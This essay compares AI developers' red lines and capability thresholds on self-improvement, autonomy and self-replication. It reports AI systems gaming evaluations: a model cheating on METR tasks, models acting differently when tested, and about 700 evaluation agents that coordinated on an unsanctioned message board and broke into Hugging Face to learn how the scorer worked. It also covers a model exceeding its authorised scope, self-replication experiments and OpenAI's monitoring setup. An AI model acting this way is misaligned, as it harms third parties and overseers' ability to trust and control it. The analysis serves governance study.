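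Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed, and it counts even an acceleration that the company only expects. OpenAI's top threshold is higher, at five times, but crossing it requires a halt. Which company is being more careful depends on what one thinks happens between a twofold and a fivefold acceleration. Looking only at the thresholds, or only at the consequences, would give the wrong impression of both companies.

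Anthropic says it has since crossed its line. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company announced in an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed the line in July.

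Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much stricter, and include security that could keep a top-tier state from stealing the weights and controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can already make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and know little about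 each other's safeguards.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that paused loses its influence. This is a serious argument, but it means that the threshold triggers preparation and disclosure more reliably than restraint. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the February 2026 rewrite "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems a little too harsh, since Version 3.4 does commit the company to outside review if its models have crossed this threshold and it has removed important information from the public report. The Trust must approve the reviewer.

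### Microsoft's two documents

Microsoft uses both forms of red line. Besides Suleyman's essay and the draft Code, it has a threshold policy, which grew out of the Seoul commitments and is older than either.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, as Microsoft first published it in February 2025, begins with a quick screening of its most capable models for three abilities: helping with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. A model that shows signs of any of them gets a deeper assessment and a rating from low to critical, and senior executives or their delegates decide what happens next. (OpenAI has a document with the same title, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation that this document applies.)

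The Code sets rules for how a model behaves, while the *Framework* sets thresholds for what it can do. A model that can run a software project alone for a month complies with the Code if it always stops when told to. Under the *Framework*, it may still need further safeguards before release, because its training could fail in an unfamiliar situation, or someone could steal the weights and remove the training. A much weaker model that ignored a request to stop would break the Code without coming near a threshold.

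The two forms of red line can also interfere with each other. A model trained on the Code will refuse to help with most cyberattacks, so simply asking for help won't show a tester how capable it is. To measure the ability, Microsoft would have to test a version without the refusals, or try hard to get past them.

The *Framework* also contains Microsoft's closest thing to a definite promise to stop. The 2025 text commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Unlike Suleyman's remark about systems that could "run away from us", this commitment comes with an assessment and named decision-makers. Much depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, but an engineer who thought a project had become dangerous would probably get further by citing the *Framework* than by citing the essay.

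### Why the alarm has to sound early

Models keep improving while a company runs tests and installs safeguards. If the company waits until a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, the model may be well past it before the protections are ready. Google DeepMind therefore runs early-warning evaluations and starts applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The warning needs to come earlier when capabilities grow faster.

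Suppose a company wants safeguards in place before a model can complete 40-hour projects on its own. It tests every three months and takes another three months to install the safeguards. In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and is ready three months after that, so the total delay, D, is six months. If the length of project the model can manage doubles every four months (d = 4), it doubles 6/4 = 1.5 times during the delay, and grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. To protect a threshold T, the alarm must therefore sound at

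T / 2^(D/d) = 40 / 2.8 ≈ 14 hours,

which is about 35% of the threshold. Testing every month would cut D to four months and raise the alarm level to 20 hours, or 50%. If capability doubled every three months instead, and D stayed at six, the alarm would have to sound at 10 hours.

The figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's policy. They are based on the assumptions that capability grows at a constant rate, that one number captures the danger, that the delay never overruns, and that the tests are accurate. In practice, capability often jumps when a developer finishes a new model. If poor prompting made a model look half as able as it was, the alarm would have to move down again, from 14 hours to 7. The assumption that the company keeps improving the model while it installs the safeguards is cautious, because a company that paused would need a smaller margin.

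For self-improvement, the assumption most likely to fail is the constant rate, because a model that speeds up AI research shortens the doubling time. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two just as the model passes 14 hours. Six months later, the model can manage projects of about 113 hours, nearly three times the level the company wanted to guard. Anthropic appears to have had some trouble with this in practice. Zinner found that Anthropic first warned in its stock-market filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later added that this had occurred before.

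Under Anthropic's original policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company was to test again at each fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model's effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. If effective compute doubled every four months, the company would have a little over two months to install safeguards.

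In 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much its models would soon improve. It admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and argued that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. The honesty is welcome, but an informal margin is much harder for outsiders to check.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

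OpenAI went through the whole procedure with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. According to the critique of the 2025 framework, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the framework.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company based this conclusion on the views of experts and only a few days of internal evaluations. If the model was Critical, the company was required to halt development until it had specified safeguards.

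OpenAI let training and testing of Astra continue only where they met its strictest security rules. By 18 August some of this work met those rules, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers had moved them to better-protected environments. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools; it had previously required this only for training and evaluations.

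OpenAI's monitoring system uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at each token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%.

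OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it experimented at a smaller scale. It gave two reasons, the threshold and the break-in at Hugging Face. Straight after the break-in, it had already suspended work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with access to the internet. The threshold probably made the response stricter and longer, but we can't tell from these events what it would have achieved without the embarrassing break-in a few weeks earlier.

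OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Two days later the company began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities in that field.

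At the framework's highest level, the duty to "halt further development" lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it can delay a release for less time than the wording suggests. OpenAI judged that it had those safeguards and released the model 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement.

OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI apparently withheld this model because of its behaviour, though it had put the earlier Astra on sale after that model crossed the Critical capability threshold.

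### Acting before the evidence is in

The "cannot rule out" finding in August had precedents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

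Under a strict reading of an if-then commitment, the safeguards begin when someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, whereas under the precautionary reading they begin once the developer can no longer show that the model lacks it. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was precautionary in this sense. Anthropic could deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to put the stronger safeguards in place and test again to check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

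Precaution is sensible when tests cannot settle the question, and the companies deserve credit for not waiting for proof. They also gave up little in those three cases, because the safeguards were mostly filters, monitoring and security that they had been preparing anyway, and the products went on sale as planned. A company gives up far more by acting on mere suspicion when the response is to stop training. Astra is the only one of these cases in which a company had to consider that, and the company kept part of the work going.

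When Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It did not declare a crossing, but this promise was close to what its policy would have required after one. The drawback is that a company that always acts early may never learn where the threshold was. Its record then shows when it became unsure, which depends on the quality of its tests as much as on the model.

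### The case for thresholds

Companies that use thresholds argue that restrictions should follow evidence. Google DeepMind wants to address risks "in proportion to their severity", and Anthropic has described its own approach as proportional since 2023. Most models do not come near a catastrophic ability, and people use them for help with medicine, programming or schoolwork. A developer that refused to build any general-purpose model would give up those benefits because of a danger that might arrive much later or in a different form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he came to AI from biology in the hope of better treatments for disease, and he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. On that view, companies should work out which safeguards each model needs, and a threshold policy at least forces them to do so.

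Cybersecurity is perhaps the best example in favor of thresholds. The skill that lets Astra break into a well-protected system also lets it find flaws for the owner to repair. A pledge never to build a model with that skill would take it away from defenders. A threshold lets a company offer the skill to vetted users and withhold it from everyone else. This works only if the vetting and refusals are reliable, which is why OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) predicts that safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models improve.

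Thresholds also give people inside a company a reason to prepare. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the successes of its earlier policies. Some evidence supports this. One of the safeguards planned for the AI research threshold was a way of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) that would outperform all the participants in the company's public reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed an automated system for this on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target and about a month before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and the system covers only its filters against biological weapons. Still, without a written threshold, the project could easily have lost out to work for customers.

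Companies with these policies increasingly accept that thresholds would work better if everyone shared them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the limits could move as safety techniques improved. The test at the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Suleyman has a similar reason for putting containment first.

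OpenAI favours a capability scale based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Under the proposal, being careful would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, since all companies would face the same conditions, but the question of who would enforce the limits remains open.

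## Which line is better defined

A red line is well defined if people who know the facts agree about whether a developer has crossed it. By that standard, thresholds do better than promises never to build on self-improvement. They also do somewhat better on autonomy, though partly because they measure something slightly different. The two forms differ much less on self-replication.

Suleyman's red lines sound firm but are poorly defined. On 30 November 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Two engineers could agree about how a model behaved in every test and still disagree about whether it was aligned, because people don't agree on how much misbehaviour an aligned model may show. His statement about consciousness is harder still to apply. At the start of November, he wrote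 that if consciousness "started to emerge in training", he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design it out, as the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports. Researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so even complete access to the model would not show whether consciousness had emerged.

A line can also be clear but too far away to be much use. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry now uses "superintelligence" for a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at all tasks. Most people would recognise such a system if they saw one. But a system that outperformed all humans combined at everything except writing poetry would not qualify, and it would presumably be just as dangerous.

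### Pursuing self-improvement and warning about it

When Suleyman launched his superintelligence team in November 2025, he said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), "and we are also pursuing RSI, and we should" (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*). He called the decision about when and how to let AI systems learn on their own "a difficult one to manage". He also described himself and his colleagues as accelerationists, who want technology to move as fast as possible within some constraints.

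A year later he sounded more worried. In November 2026 he discussed models that produce training material and tests for their successors. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that he called AI improving AI a dangerous capability, and notes that Microsoft was meanwhile putting AI agents on Windows 11 computers. That same month, the Los Angeles Times described Microsoft as building towards self-improving superintelligence, in the belief that people could align and control it.

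These statements are compatible if Suleyman objects only to self-improvement that people do not control. The system he once called "the anti-goal" would improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently. A company can pursue self-improvement without building a system that does all three. This is probably what he means, and it is a reasonable position, but it puts Microsoft's line at the loss of human control and does not rule out building self-improving AI.

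Microsoft already seems to do some of what he described. MAI-Thinking-1, which wrote the sample conversations for the Humanist AI Evaluations, has helped write tests for its successors, at least in a small way.

Microsoft's position on training material is less clear. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* reports that Suleyman refuses to let the company "distill" from existing AI models, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Those existing models could include Microsoft's own. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says only that the company trained a model without distillation from third-party models. This narrower rule would allow an older Microsoft model to write exercises for a newer one.

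*Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Suleyman credited the success of MAI Code 2, a programming model unveiled at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026, to "a hill-climbing machine that we have built". Hill climbing is an engineer's term for making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. This is ordinary engineering if people come up with the changes, but a simple form of recursive self-improvement if a model generates them, runs the tests and keeps the winners. Most laboratories probably do a mixture of the two, and a promise never to build self-improving AI would not specify how much of this work their engineers may leave to the model.

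### Where a "never" would break

Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes human involvement in recursive self-improvement as "limited". Anthropic's figures show how much this definition depends on what counts as limited.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision, a level of automation the company labels AL4. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

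Anthropic has not promised never to build self-improving AI. If it had, the date it broke that promise would depend on how the promise was interpreted.

| What the promise might forbid | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| AI does any of the work on its successor | Broken before February 2025 |
| AI writes most of the code | Broken by May 2026 |
| AI leads a quarter of research and development | Broken by August 2026 |
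| AI leads most of research and development | Not broken in August 2026 |
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Not broken |

Informed people could defend any of these readings. Anthropic would have broken three of them, at dates spread over at least a year and a half. The strictest reading would have forbidden a programmer's autocomplete, while the loosest would allow a company to automate almost everything as long as a person still gave final approval.

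Anthropic measured all of this itself and acknowledges using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The figures may still be right, and a company that wanted to look cautious would have had reasons to publish lower ones. But deciding who led a project takes judgement. If a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs twenty experiments, and the researcher throws out the analysis and asks for a better one, a rater could reasonably say that either of them led the project.

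The first three readings also have little to do with speed, which is the main reason people worry about self-improvement. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a researcher's working time, and that AI now does 80% of it instantly. The AI has removed 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the work, so the researcher finishes in 0.6 of the time, and the speed-up is

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7.

Even if AI wrote all of the code, the speed-up would be only 1 / 0.5 = 2. This leaves out the extra experiments that become worth trying once code takes less effort to write, which could matter a lot. Still, a company could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code while its research moved less than twice as fast. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic did not declare its doubling threshold met until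 November.

### Is a doubling any clearer?

A threshold set at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress depends only on the result, so nobody has to settle who led the work. It applies whether the AI wrote the code, chose the experiments or produced the training data. To use it, the company needs a measure of progress, a normal rate to compare it with, and a period over which to make the comparison.

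The measurement period matters because progress comes in steps. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and each one gains 5 points on some index of ability, for a normal rate of 10 points a year. Over any three months the company sees a gain of either 0 or 5 points, equivalent to 0 or 20 points a year. Every quarter with a release therefore looks like a doubling, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. Measuring over twelve months removes these false alarms, since the gain is then always 10 points. But if the pace really did double, the twelve-month figure would take a full year to reach 20. OpenAI's framework refers to a speed-up sustained for several months, which is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection.

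The company also has to decide what caused the doubling, because it could double its rate of progress by buying far more computing power, without automating anything. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if automation is plausibly the cause, and people can disagree about what is plausible.

METR and Anthropic disagreed, but not by much. METR thought a crossing was plausible in July, about four months from the date of Anthropic's announcement, and both were arguing about the same quantity. People who disagreed about a promise never to build self-improving AI would first have to agree on what the promise meant.

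Most of this advantage comes from having a number. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that has "substantially accelerated" progress has no number, and OpenAI's High threshold depends on a comparison with a good mid-career engineer. Both are only a little easier to apply than Suleyman's sentences. A promise never to build something could also be more precise if it named a step that leaves a record. For example, a company could promise never to start a large training run without a named person's approval, which anyone with access to the records could check.

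No one could easily check whether a person's approval meant anything. If engineers produce eight times as much code and spend the same number of hours reviewing it, they have one-eighth of the time for each line. At some point a person who approves everything is barely participating, but it would be hard to say when.

### How much autonomy is too much

Everyone accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reports that Suleyman wrote, in an essay on the draft Code, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control", which implies that a system can have more or less autonomy.

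Microsoft already sells AI with some autonomy. It describes MAI-Code-1-Flash, which it built into the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, as an "agentic" coding model, meaning one that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The model is fairly small, with 5 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at any one time), and Microsoft compares it to Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's regular models. A promise to build nothing with any autonomy would rule out products like this, so somebody has to decide how much autonomy to allow.

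Choosing where to draw a line on autonomy is difficult because autonomy varies in several ways that don't always increase together. One agent might spend a week sorting a museum's photographs in a folder it cannot leave. Another might run for only ten seconds at a time but be able to make payments from a company's bank account without asking. The photograph agent goes far longer without supervision, but the payment agent can do far more damage before anyone notices. Two people who knew everything about both agents might well disagree about which was more autonomous.

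Suleyman was more specific when he spoke to the BBC. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*, he objected to designing AI that sets its own goals or that gains money or assets. The part about money is unusually well defined for a promise of this kind, because an accountant could find out, without a theory of autonomy, whether an AI system controlled an account.

The part about goals is much less clear, as one of Suleyman's examples shows. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he imagined giving an AI a general instruction to invent a product that people would find valuable. The AI would come up with the product, write to manufacturers, negotiate the price and find a drop shipper, a supplier that sends goods straight to the buyer. As with the shop's system in the case of Alder, the invented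 company, it is arguable whether the AI would be setting its own goals. The rule about money is quicker to apply, since the system would break it as soon as it kept the takings in its own account.

Developers who use thresholds usually look at how long a task a model can complete without help. This is better defined, but it measures only ability, not permission. An operator can leave a model that could work alone for two days with very little autonomy by making it ask before every step, or give a weak model a good deal of autonomy by running it in a continuous loop with a credit card. A threshold of this kind can therefore classify a model clearly without accounting for the agent that a customer builds from it. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that it was important to distinguish a dangerous model from the dangerous uses of one. The distinction is fair, but a developer that sells a model for use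 in agents is still partly responsible for those uses.

### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

Researchers have been arguing since 2024 about whether AI systems have crossed the self-replication line, even though it looks easier to define because a system either has made a working copy of itself or hasn't.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to software that let each use a computer. They told each model to replicate itself and gave no further help. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy of the model was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen system in 90%. The researchers pointed out that OpenAI and Google had given the lowest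 risk rating for self-replication to their own leading models, which were more capable than the two tested. In a 2025 study, the group reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could replicate themselves.

Critics mostly accepted that the copying had happened but disputed that it was what people had feared. The researchers had told the systems to make the copies, on computers the researchers controlled, and had left the model's files within reach. The systems did not have to steal protected weights, pay for a server or keep running while somebody tried to remove them. Critics argued that the experiment showed only that a model could copy its own files and start a program, which is routine work for a system administrator and which a short script could do.

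The Fudan group can reasonably reply that the Beijing scientists drew their line at what an AI system is *able* to do without human approval and assistance. The systems in the experiment had been given an instruction, but nobody assisted them with the steps. Knowing about an ability before it becomes dangerous is also useful. Still, no system spread to computers that its operators had not assigned to it, so the title overstates the results.

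In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were used. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

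The 50% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10,

which passes 50% once p is about 6.7%. A model could therefore reach the mark while failing fourteen times out of fifteen. Real replication would also require all four areas in sequence. If a model had an even chance of getting through each one, and the chances were independent, it would complete the whole sequence with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%. It would also need to be allowed ten attempts at every stage, and a company that noticed the first nine would probably do something about it.

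The institute reported at the end of 2025 that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its replication tests. It thought an attempt under real-world conditions was still unlikely to succeed. Models have become much more capable since then, so these results are weak evidence about the best ones today.

Both forms of red line face the same difficulty with self-replication. A promise never to build a system that can copy itself has a stricter consequence than a threshold, but the developer still has to test for that ability and choose a pass mark, just as it would for a threshold. By the Fudan standard, such a promise would have been broken in 2024, because models that anyone could download already met that standard. If the standard is completing the full sequence in RepliBench, the promise was probably still unbroken well into 2025.

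A developer could instead promise never to *train* a model to copy itself. That promise would be well defined, but it would have allowed every model in these experiments, because all were general-purpose systems that picked up the ability along with many others.

### When the measurement gives three answers

Thresholds do well in most of these comparisons because they refer to something measurable, but the measurements are often much less certain than the thresholds suggest.

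The usual measure of how long a model can work alone is METR's task horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because when t equals H the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.

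A company that sets a threshold at "40-hour projects" has to say how reliably the model must complete them. Suppose the log-odds of success on a project of length t are b log₂(H / t), where H is the project length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is 0.6 for illustration. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, the log-odds must be ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(H / t) must be about 2.3 and t must be about a fifth of H. A model that completes 40-hour projects half the time would then complete only 8-hour projects 80% of the time. If the threshold doesn't specify a success rate, people who agree on every result could still disagree about whether this model has reached it.

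Writing the success rate into the threshold easily fixes that problem, but uncertainty in the measurement is harder to deal with. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A company with a 40-hour threshold could not have told whether the model had crossed it. The top of the interval is about six and a half times the bottom, which amounts to nearly eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. A company could be unsure for that long whether a halt is due. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

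A company can still write a rule for such cases. A rule to act whenever the top of the interval passes the threshold would require action on the Mythos result, while a rule to act only when the bottom passes it would not. The companies that treated "cannot rule out" as a reason for stronger safeguards were applying a version of the first, more cautious rule. A similar rule would be difficult to add to most promises never to build. Microsoft, for example, could sell very few agents if it had to treat every agent that *might* be setting its own goals as one that was.

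METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret because the model cheated on some of the tasks by exploiting weaknesses in the test. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

More testing might narrow the interval for Mythos Preview, but it would not settle how to score cheating. People can agree on exactly what the model did in the same attempts and still give answers that differ by a factor of about 25, depending on whether they count cheating as failure or success. That makes a 40-hour threshold as badly defined as anything in Suleyman's essay, and it gives a developer that wants a particular answer some room to choose it. There is a good case for counting cheating as failure, since the model did not do the task.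 If the threshold is meant to warn of danger, there is also a good case for counting it as success, because a model that finds its own way round a test may find its way round a safeguard. Thresholds, too, can contain I-know-it-when-I-see-it definitions, usually in the scoring rules, where fewer people will read them.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a score may not describe what they do elsewhere.

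### Four hard cases

The cases below use a simple version of each form. The promise is never to build AI that improves itself, copies itself or acts with high autonomy. The thresholds are a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, the ability to complete every step of replication, and a stated task horizon.

The thresholds give a usable answer more often, but a clear answer can still be the wrong one to rely on. In the second case, a company could hand over a large part of its research to a model without crossing its threshold until progress sped up. In the fourth, the model is correctly rated as weak under the threshold, but the agent can still empty people's accounts. The promise at least addresses the right concern in both cases, though its wording doesn't settle what the developer may do.

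| Case | Promise never to build | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes most of the code for its successor, but people approve it | Disputed. Some would say that approval keeps people in charge, and others that they can no longer review so much code properly | Not crossed on this fact alone. The company has to compare its pace of progress with a normal year |
| A model makes its successor's training data | Disputed. Literally, AI is improving AI, but people may still choose the data and run the training | Not crossed unless progress doubles, even if the model has taken over much of the work |
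| A model can copy itself, though nobody trained it to | Broken if the promise covers what the company builds, and kept if it covers only what the company designs | Crossed if the model gets through the complete sequence at the stated success rate. How it acquired the ability is irrelevant |
| A customer builds a highly autonomous agent from a modest model | Probably kept, since the developer built only the model. Less clear if the developer advertised it for agents | Not crossed. The model's horizon is short, however much freedom the customer gives it |

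## Dangerous properties that nobody designed

A model that can copy itself, although nobody trained it to, is an awkward case for a promise never to build such a thing. If models like that were rare, the problem would be minor. The main objection to design-refusal pledges is that they may be normal. It runs as follows:

1. Dangerous abilities can arise from general training, without anyone aiming for them.
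2. A promise about design covers only what the developer intends.
3. A developer can therefore keep the promise while the danger arrives anyway.

There is good evidence that general training produces unplanned abilities. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step with vast computing power to produce a system whose overall workings they can't fully describe. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company.

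In the same essay, from September, he wrote that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research but was not making this a priority. They became very good at it anyway. He returned to the subject on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI upgraded to a stronger underlying model, and answers to long-standing problems began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. The jump seems to have come from a better general-purpose predictor rather than a special mathematics project. It wasn't strictly an accident, though, since OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for over a year.

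General training can also leave models with weaknesses that nobody wanted. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that a model it trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI based some of its tests for long-running models on failures it had already observed, which is sensible but only helps with kinds of failure that have happened before.

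Depending on how strictly one reads it, a promise could reasonably cover foreseeable results as well as intended ones. A builder whose balconies keep collapsing can't excuse himself for long by saying he designed them to stay up. Similarly, a developer that knows larger models tend to be better at hacking has more or less chosen a better hacker when it trains a larger model. This reading would cover abilities that have emerged before, but not those that nobody foresaw. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects more unforeseen abilities soon, but that he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

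### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are probably the best test of this objection so far. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

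The agents attacked another company's systems, apparently as a step towards doing well at an ordinary task. People could argue about whether they had set their own goal. Pachocki notes that they followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training.

A company that had promised never to *design* AI that escapes human control could have kept that promise throughout this incident, so the incident supports the objection's conclusion. It gives less support to the premise about unplanned abilities, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and can't have been very surprised to find some. The part nobody had designed was the behavior: the message board, the joint attack and the interest in the scorer. OpenAI has since cited the incident in connection with risks that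 do not start with malicious humans.

The incident also raises a problem for capability thresholds, because they depend on tests for dangerous abilities and the agents did the damage during such a test. A company that refused to build models with strong hacking skills would have had less reason to run the test. But a company that trained general models and skipped the testing might have learned about the same conduct from its customers.

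### What each form misses

Whether engineers wanted a property and whether the system has it are separate questions, so there are four possible cases.

| | The system has the dangerous ability | The system lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers designed for it | Both forms apply | The refusal applies. The threshold misses this case, because a test would find nothing |
| Nobody designed for it | The refusal misses this case. The threshold applies, provided that somebody tests for the ability | Neither form applies, and neither needs to |

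Capability thresholds miss the case where a laboratory sets out to build an agent that can spread across the internet but produces one too weak to do it. If the laboratory keeps trying, it may well succeed, and by then it will have committed staff, code and money to the project. A promise never to build such an agent would have ruled out the project from the start. But these promises miss a worse case, where a finished system is already dangerous though nobody designed it to be.

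The threshold has the advantage shown in the table only if someone thought to test for the ability. Otherwise, a developer with a threshold policy is in the same position as one with a design pledge, and may feel safer than it should. The table also leaves out conduct, which was the main problem in July. Neither a promise about design nor a measurement of ability would reveal that kind of problem.

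### Refusing the ingredients

Someone who favours refusal can reply that developers can refuse the ingredients that make the ability dangerous without refusing the ability itself. These ingredients include open-ended goals, training loops that run unattended, and reasoning that people cannot read. Engineers seem to choose whether to include them.

Refusing open-ended goals would probably have made little difference in July, because the agents had a limited task and broke into another company's systems anyway. A rule about monitoring would have been more useful, because OpenAI did not then monitor every test in which models could use tools. If the company had promised never to run hundreds of capable agents without full monitoring, an engineer could have seen before the evaluation started that it would break the promise.

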